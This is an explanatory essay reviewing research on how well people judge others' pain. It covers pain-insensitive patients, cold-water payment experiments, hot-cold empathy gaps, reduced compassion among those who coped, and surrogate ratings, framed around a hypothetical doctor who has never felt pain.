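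These patients are the closest real people to the doctor, but she knows far more than they do and has felt far less. She would know how far the skateboarder's spine had bent and what thousands of people with the same injury had said about it, so she would have no reason to rate his pain too low. But she has never felt anything bad, whereas the patients have presumably been sad, frightened and embarrassed. Clinicians have even described a patient with the condition whose only experience of pain was tension headaches, which the clinicians connected with bereavement. So the patients resemble the doctor who had been seasick and had grieved, and they can't show how well someone who had never felt anything unpleasant would judge pain.

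### What happens in their brains

Seeing someone in pain activates parts of the brain that are also active when the viewer is in pain. Some researchers concluded that people understand another's pain by simulating it with their own pain system. People who had never felt pain offered a good test of this theory, because they would have nothing to simulate and should have to work out what others feel by deliberately taking their perspective (Medical Xpress, 2009).

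In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people as they watched films of injuries and of faces in pain. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes them as saying they expected the patients to show less activity in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. Jarrett's *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (2009) reports that both groups showed activity there. Danziger's team suggested that these regions respond to how upsetting a sight is and don't necessarily reproduce the pain. Grief and social exclusion also activate them, so the patients may have drawn on their own experience of those.

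More activity in these regions went with more physical arousal in the healthy people but not in the patients, which suggests that the healthy people were simulating the pain in a more bodily way. The more empathetic patients had more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that people use when they take someone else's perspective. The researchers found no such link in the healthy group. This fits the earlier finding that empathy mattered more to the patients' ratings.

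Later work gives more support to the simulation theory, at least for people who can feel pain. Rütgen and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave people a dummy painkiller. It reduced the pain they reported when hurt themselves, the pain they attributed to others, and activity in the same two regions. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, removed the effects on people's reports. So people who can feel pain seem to use part of their own pain system to judge other people's pain. This doesn't show that judging pain requires having felt it, because people who have never felt pain might judge it by other means.

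In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, Gu, Gao and colleagues examined people with damage to either the insula or the cingulate cortex and concluded that people need the anterior insula to perceive another's pain. This is compatible with what Danziger's team found, because the patients who had never felt pain had a working insula. A person may need this part of the brain, but not past experience of pain, to perceive pain in others.

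### Thirty seconds in ice water

In these studies, the two groups had led very different lives. A better-controlled way to measure the effect of experience is to take similar people and give only some of them a sample of the pain. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, did this with 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most of them held a hand in water at about 2°C for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. The control group saw the bucket and heard what the others had done, but did not put their hands in the water.

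Everyone then said yes or no to 15 offers, each combining a payment of $1, $3 or $5 with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 minutes in the water. They believed the researchers would later pick one offer at random and hold them to their answer, so they had good reason to answer honestly. They accepted fewer offers as the minutes increased, so they took duration into account, unlike the students who chose the longer of two cold-water trials.

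People who had felt the water accepted 4.2 of the 15 offers on average, compared with 9.9 in the control group. Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how intense and how distressing the pain was or would be. Read and Loewenstein mention a similar finding about childbirth, in which women who had never given birth rated labour pain as highly as women who had.

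The control group might have known roughly where the pain came on the scale without knowing how much pain at that level mattered, like the doctor who could see from the dial that a minute was an 8 but not how important it was to prevent an 8. Or they might have known how bad the water was but not been put off, because knowing it didn't frighten them. The results fit both explanations. The researchers could have tested which was right by asking the control group to guess how many offers the others had accepted. A guess of about four would suggest that they understood the pain but weren't moved by it, and a guess of ten would suggest that they had misjudged it.

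Another, more mundane explanation is that people in the control group may have been right about the first 30 seconds but not realised how much worse the cold would get over the next few minutes. Someone who had felt it build up would have been better able to predict this.

The people who had felt the water seem to have been realistic about what they could endure. Few of them drew an offer they had accepted, but all except one of those who did kept their hand in for the agreed time. They may still have been too cautious about the offers they refused, since nobody tested whether they would have minded another minute as much as they expected. Nine people dropped out of the study, and if most of them hated the water, the true difference between the groups was even larger.

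A sample of the pain was therefore much more informative than a description of the procedure. But the control group heard only what the others had done, not how it had felt. They might have refused more offers if they had also heard that people who tried the water turned down nearly three quarters of the offers. The doctor would have had that figure in her files. Although her own hand had never hurt, she could have told the control group to expect to want fewer than half as many offers once they had felt the water.

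### What remains a week later

Some of the people who had felt the water considered the offers immediately and others a week later. Those who answered after a week accepted an average of 3.9 or 5.6 offers, depending on what they had paid attention to in the water, well below the control group's 9.9. Their hands should have stopped aching by then, so aching alone doesn't explain the water's effect on their choices. The doctor also waited a week between burning her hand and signing the form, so it is at least realistic to suppose that the burn still influenced her.

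To vary people's attention, the researchers told some beforehand that the study was about how people perceive and remember cold, so that they would attend to the sensation. They told others that it was about manual dexterity, so that they would concentrate on the nut and bolt. Surprisingly, earlier experiments had found that distracting people from pain makes it more distressing. The psychologist Howard Leventhal's explanation was that trying to ignore a pain shuts out information about what it feels like but leaves the emotional distress it causes.

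Read and Loewenstein predicted that the distress would put people off more strongly at first but would be harder to remember. The results fit this prediction: distracted people who answered straight away accepted 2.6 offers on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered a week later. Among people who had attended to the cold, the averages were 4.7 and 3.9, which did not differ significantly. So attention during a pain may affect how much of it people can draw on in later decisions. A man who tries to watch television through a night with a kidney stone might suffer more than one who attends closely to the pain, yet later be more willing to risk another stone.

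Having had an experience doesn't guarantee that a later judgement of it is based on how it felt. Read and Loewenstein cite a study by Stephen Morley in which people recalled a painful experience, and none reported feeling the pain again. People may instead remember that a pain was bad at its worst, or that it followed a long fall, and infer how bad it was from that. Their beliefs can also take the place of memory. In another study Read and Loewenstein cite, women recorded their distress every day, and the records showed little or no increase during menstruation. When the women looked back, they remembered an increase, as their theories about menstruation led them to expect.

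### Judging while cold, tired or left out

Loewenstein has argued that people who aren't experiencing a strong feeling underestimate how much it would affect them. He calls this a hot-cold empathy gap, where "hot" means having such a feeling and "cold" means not having it. Many pregnant women who knew what labour was like from an earlier birth told researchers, before going into labour again, that they didn't want an anaesthetic, and later changed their minds.

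In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) looked for the same gap in judgements about the treatment of prisoners. The law usually defines torture by how severe the pain is, which someone has to judge. In four experiments, people were more likely to call an interrogation method torture or unethical if they were feeling a mild version of the discomfort it would cause, such as cold, tiredness or social exclusion.

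The difference doesn't by itself show who was mistaken. The researchers point out that people in discomfort might overestimate the pain of torture, people in comfort might underestimate it, or both. They tested this in their fourth experiment and concluded that people who weren't in pain were underestimating the pain of torture. That would be worrying, because the people who write rules about interrogation are usually warm and rested when they write them.

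Presumably, everyone in the comfortable groups had been cold, tired and left out before, and so knew from experience how these states feel. They may never have felt anything as bad as what a prisoner goes through, but the same was true of the people with cold hands. The difference in judgements was therefore between people who had felt something in the past and people who were feeling it at the time. The doctor's colleague, who has felt a lot of pain but feels fine today, is in the same position as the comfortable groups.

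Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, complain that research on empathy gaps usually fails to separate being in a state from knowing how it feels, because people who are in a state also have fresh knowledge of it. One of their studies separated the two. They gave some students a tedious 20-minute test that involved memorising nine-digit numbers, and told them that employers used it to assess staff. All 135 students read about an employee who had wanted to do well on the test but became too tired halfway through to finish it. One group read the story while still tired from taking the test, another took the test and read the story a week later, and a third never took it.

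The tired students rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100, students who had never taken the test rated it at 47, and those who had taken it a week before rated it at 42. The first and last groups both knew the test at first hand, so the difference of about 12 points between them came from tiredness rather than from knowing what the test was like. The three groups ranked in the same order when asked whether the employee should keep the job.

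The doctor shouldn't necessarily make her decisions while in pain, because feeling one kind of pain can distort a comparison between two. If her colleague had a burned hand when he chose between Ann and Ben, he might judge Ann's burn more accurately but still underestimate the pain of Ben's kidney stone, and so give the dose to the wrong patient. Someone comparing cold with sleep deprivation would do better to be in both states or neither.

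### Less sympathy from those who coped

The students who had finished the memory test judged the employee most harshly. Ruttan and colleagues think this is because people who have got through something hard can't fully recall how distressing it was, but do remember that they managed it. Both make the difficulty seem smaller than it was, so they may wonder why somebody else can't manage it too.

Researchers had 54 participants read a story about Pat at an event in Chicago where people plunge into icy water in March. Pat had been determined to take the plunge but gave up because he couldn't bear the cold. People who read about him before their own plunge rated their compassion for him at 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Those who read about him afterwards rated it at 3.5, and they also felt more contempt for him.

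Another study compared people who were unemployed, people who had been unemployed but now had a job, and people who had never been out of work. All 227 participants read about a man who failed to find work and started selling drugs. Those who had found work again felt the least compassion for him and considered unemployment the least difficult to overcome. The researchers' analysis suggested that they felt less compassion partly because they considered unemployment easier to overcome. But the researchers didn't assign people to the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

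These two results and those for the memory test don't support the claim equally. In the memory test and unemployment studies, Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had come through a hardship with a combined group of people still going through it and people who had never faced it. If the three groups were of equal size, a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the difference between people who had come through the hardship and those who had never faced it would not reach the usual standard of statistical significance in either study. The case for reduced compassion depends more on the icy plunge study and a study of bullying, which compared those two groups directly.

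In the bullying study, 323 people read about a high school student. In one version, other students bullied him until he lost control and injured several people. Readers who had been bullied felt less compassion for him than other readers (4.9 against 5.4). In another version, he kept enduring the bullying, and readers who had been bullied felt slightly more compassion for him (6.0 against 5.7), although that difference could easily be due to chance. In a third version, he was violent out of grief for a dead sibling, and readers who had been bullied felt about as much compassion for him as other readers.

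So the people who had been bullied hadn't simply become less sympathetic. Earlier studies that Ruttan and colleagues cite also found that experience can increase sympathy. For instance, people who had experienced acne felt more sympathy for a teenager with acne than people who hadn't. Experience seems to reduce sympathy mainly when the other person fails to cope.

Most people don't expect this result. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent student more leniently, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying over the one who had never been bullied.

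These studies measured compassion and blame. They did not record people's memories of how much the plunge or the bullying had hurt, or compare those memories with what people had felt at the time. The doctor's colleague may remember accurately that his own kidney stone was agony and still have little patience with Ben for begging, because he got through his without a painkiller. Even if he knows the feeling perfectly, remembering that he coped can weaken his motive to help.

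The memory of having managed may explain most of the effect. Someone who had failed the memory test, or had never found another job, would also know what it was like but wouldn't think "I managed". Ruttan and colleagues came close to testing this when they checked whether people who had fought back against bullies were kinder to the violent student. They found no significant difference, but only 46 people had fought back, too few for the result to be conclusive. The doctor has never coped with pain, so she can't make the colleague's mistake about Ben, though she could make it about something else, such as the exams she passed while her friends gave up.

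### One rating from a stranger

The control group in the ice-water study decided without hearing from anyone who had felt the water. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested whether hearing from someone who has had an experience helps people predict how much they will enjoy it. As Time describes the experiment, 33 undergraduate women each went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. Before meeting him, some saw his photograph and a short profile with details such as his favourite film and food. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with the same man. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy her date, then went on it. The researchers analysed 25 dates, presumably because the other women had supplied the ratings.

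The women who had seen only the number made more accurate predictions than those who had seen the photograph and profile. Gilbert's team found the same pattern in another experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation of them. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent. In a grant report to the National Science Foundation, the investigators say they replicated the results with a Korean sample. They also found that reports from strangers were as useful as reports from friends, though people expected friends' reports to be more useful.

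This is more direct evidence against relying on imagination than against relying on first-hand experience. The women could draw on their experience of many other men, but none of them had met this one. A woman who had already spent five minutes with him might well have predicted the next five better than she could from any stranger's rating. The finding is a bigger problem for Harsanyi, who wanted the colleague to compare Ann and Ben by imagining himself in their places. If people can't accurately imagine five minutes of their own lives, they are unlikely to be more accurate about the pain of someone else's kidney stone.

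To use the rating, a woman only had to repeat it. Suppose that any two women's ratings of the same man differ by 15 points on average. Anyone who predicts one woman's rating by repeating another's, including the doctor, will then be wrong by 15 points on average, even if they know nothing about men or dates. Imagining the date from a profile is more accurate only if its average error is below 15 points.

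This method depends on people reacting alike. Students at the same university may enjoy similar conversations, but they might disagree so much about blue cheese that a profile of the cheese would be more useful than a stranger's rating. Similarly, if the pain of kidney stones varies greatly between patients, a rating from the man in the next bed won't tell the doctor much about Ben's pain, so she should ask Ben.

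People tend to undervalue such reports. Gilbert's participants wrongly thought that information about the event would help them more than another person's reaction to it. He told National Geographic (*To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*) that people find it hard to believe a neighbour's experience could be a better guide than their own best guess. People may also be too ready to trust a machine over a person. In the three studies in *Evaluating Others' Pain* (Rebollo-Spaeth, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2026), 1,062 people read about someone's pain as described by the person and as measured by a brain scan, and they trusted the scan more. But researchers check scans against people's reports, so if the scans are accurate, the reports must be at least somewhat informative.

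### What each experiment varied

The table lists which kind of knowledge each experiment varied and which role of knowledge it is relevant to. None of the experiments can show that a judgement is justified. For example, people with cold hands called an interrogation method unethical more often, but this does not show that the method is unethical.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What varied | Job it bears on |
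|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues (2006) | Ratings of others' pain by people born unable to feel it and by controls | Past experience | Ranking |
| Danziger and colleagues (2009) | The same two groups' brain activity at the sight of pain | Past experience | Motivating, indirectly |
| Rütgen and colleagues | Responses to pain with and without a dummy painkiller | Present feeling | Ranking |
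| Read and Loewenstein | Offers accepted after a sample of cold or only a description, at once or a week later | Past experience, and how recent it was | Ranking or motivating |
| Nordgren and colleagues | Verdicts on interrogation methods by people in and out of mild discomfort | Present feeling | Ranking, and what people think justified |
| Ruttan and colleagues | Reactions to someone who failed to cope | Past experience, and in two studies present feeling | Motivating |
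| Gilbert and colleagues (2009) | Predictions from a stranger's rating or from details of the event | Testimony | Predicting |
| Rebollo-Spaeth and colleagues | Trust in a person's own report or in a brain scan | Testimony | Ranking |
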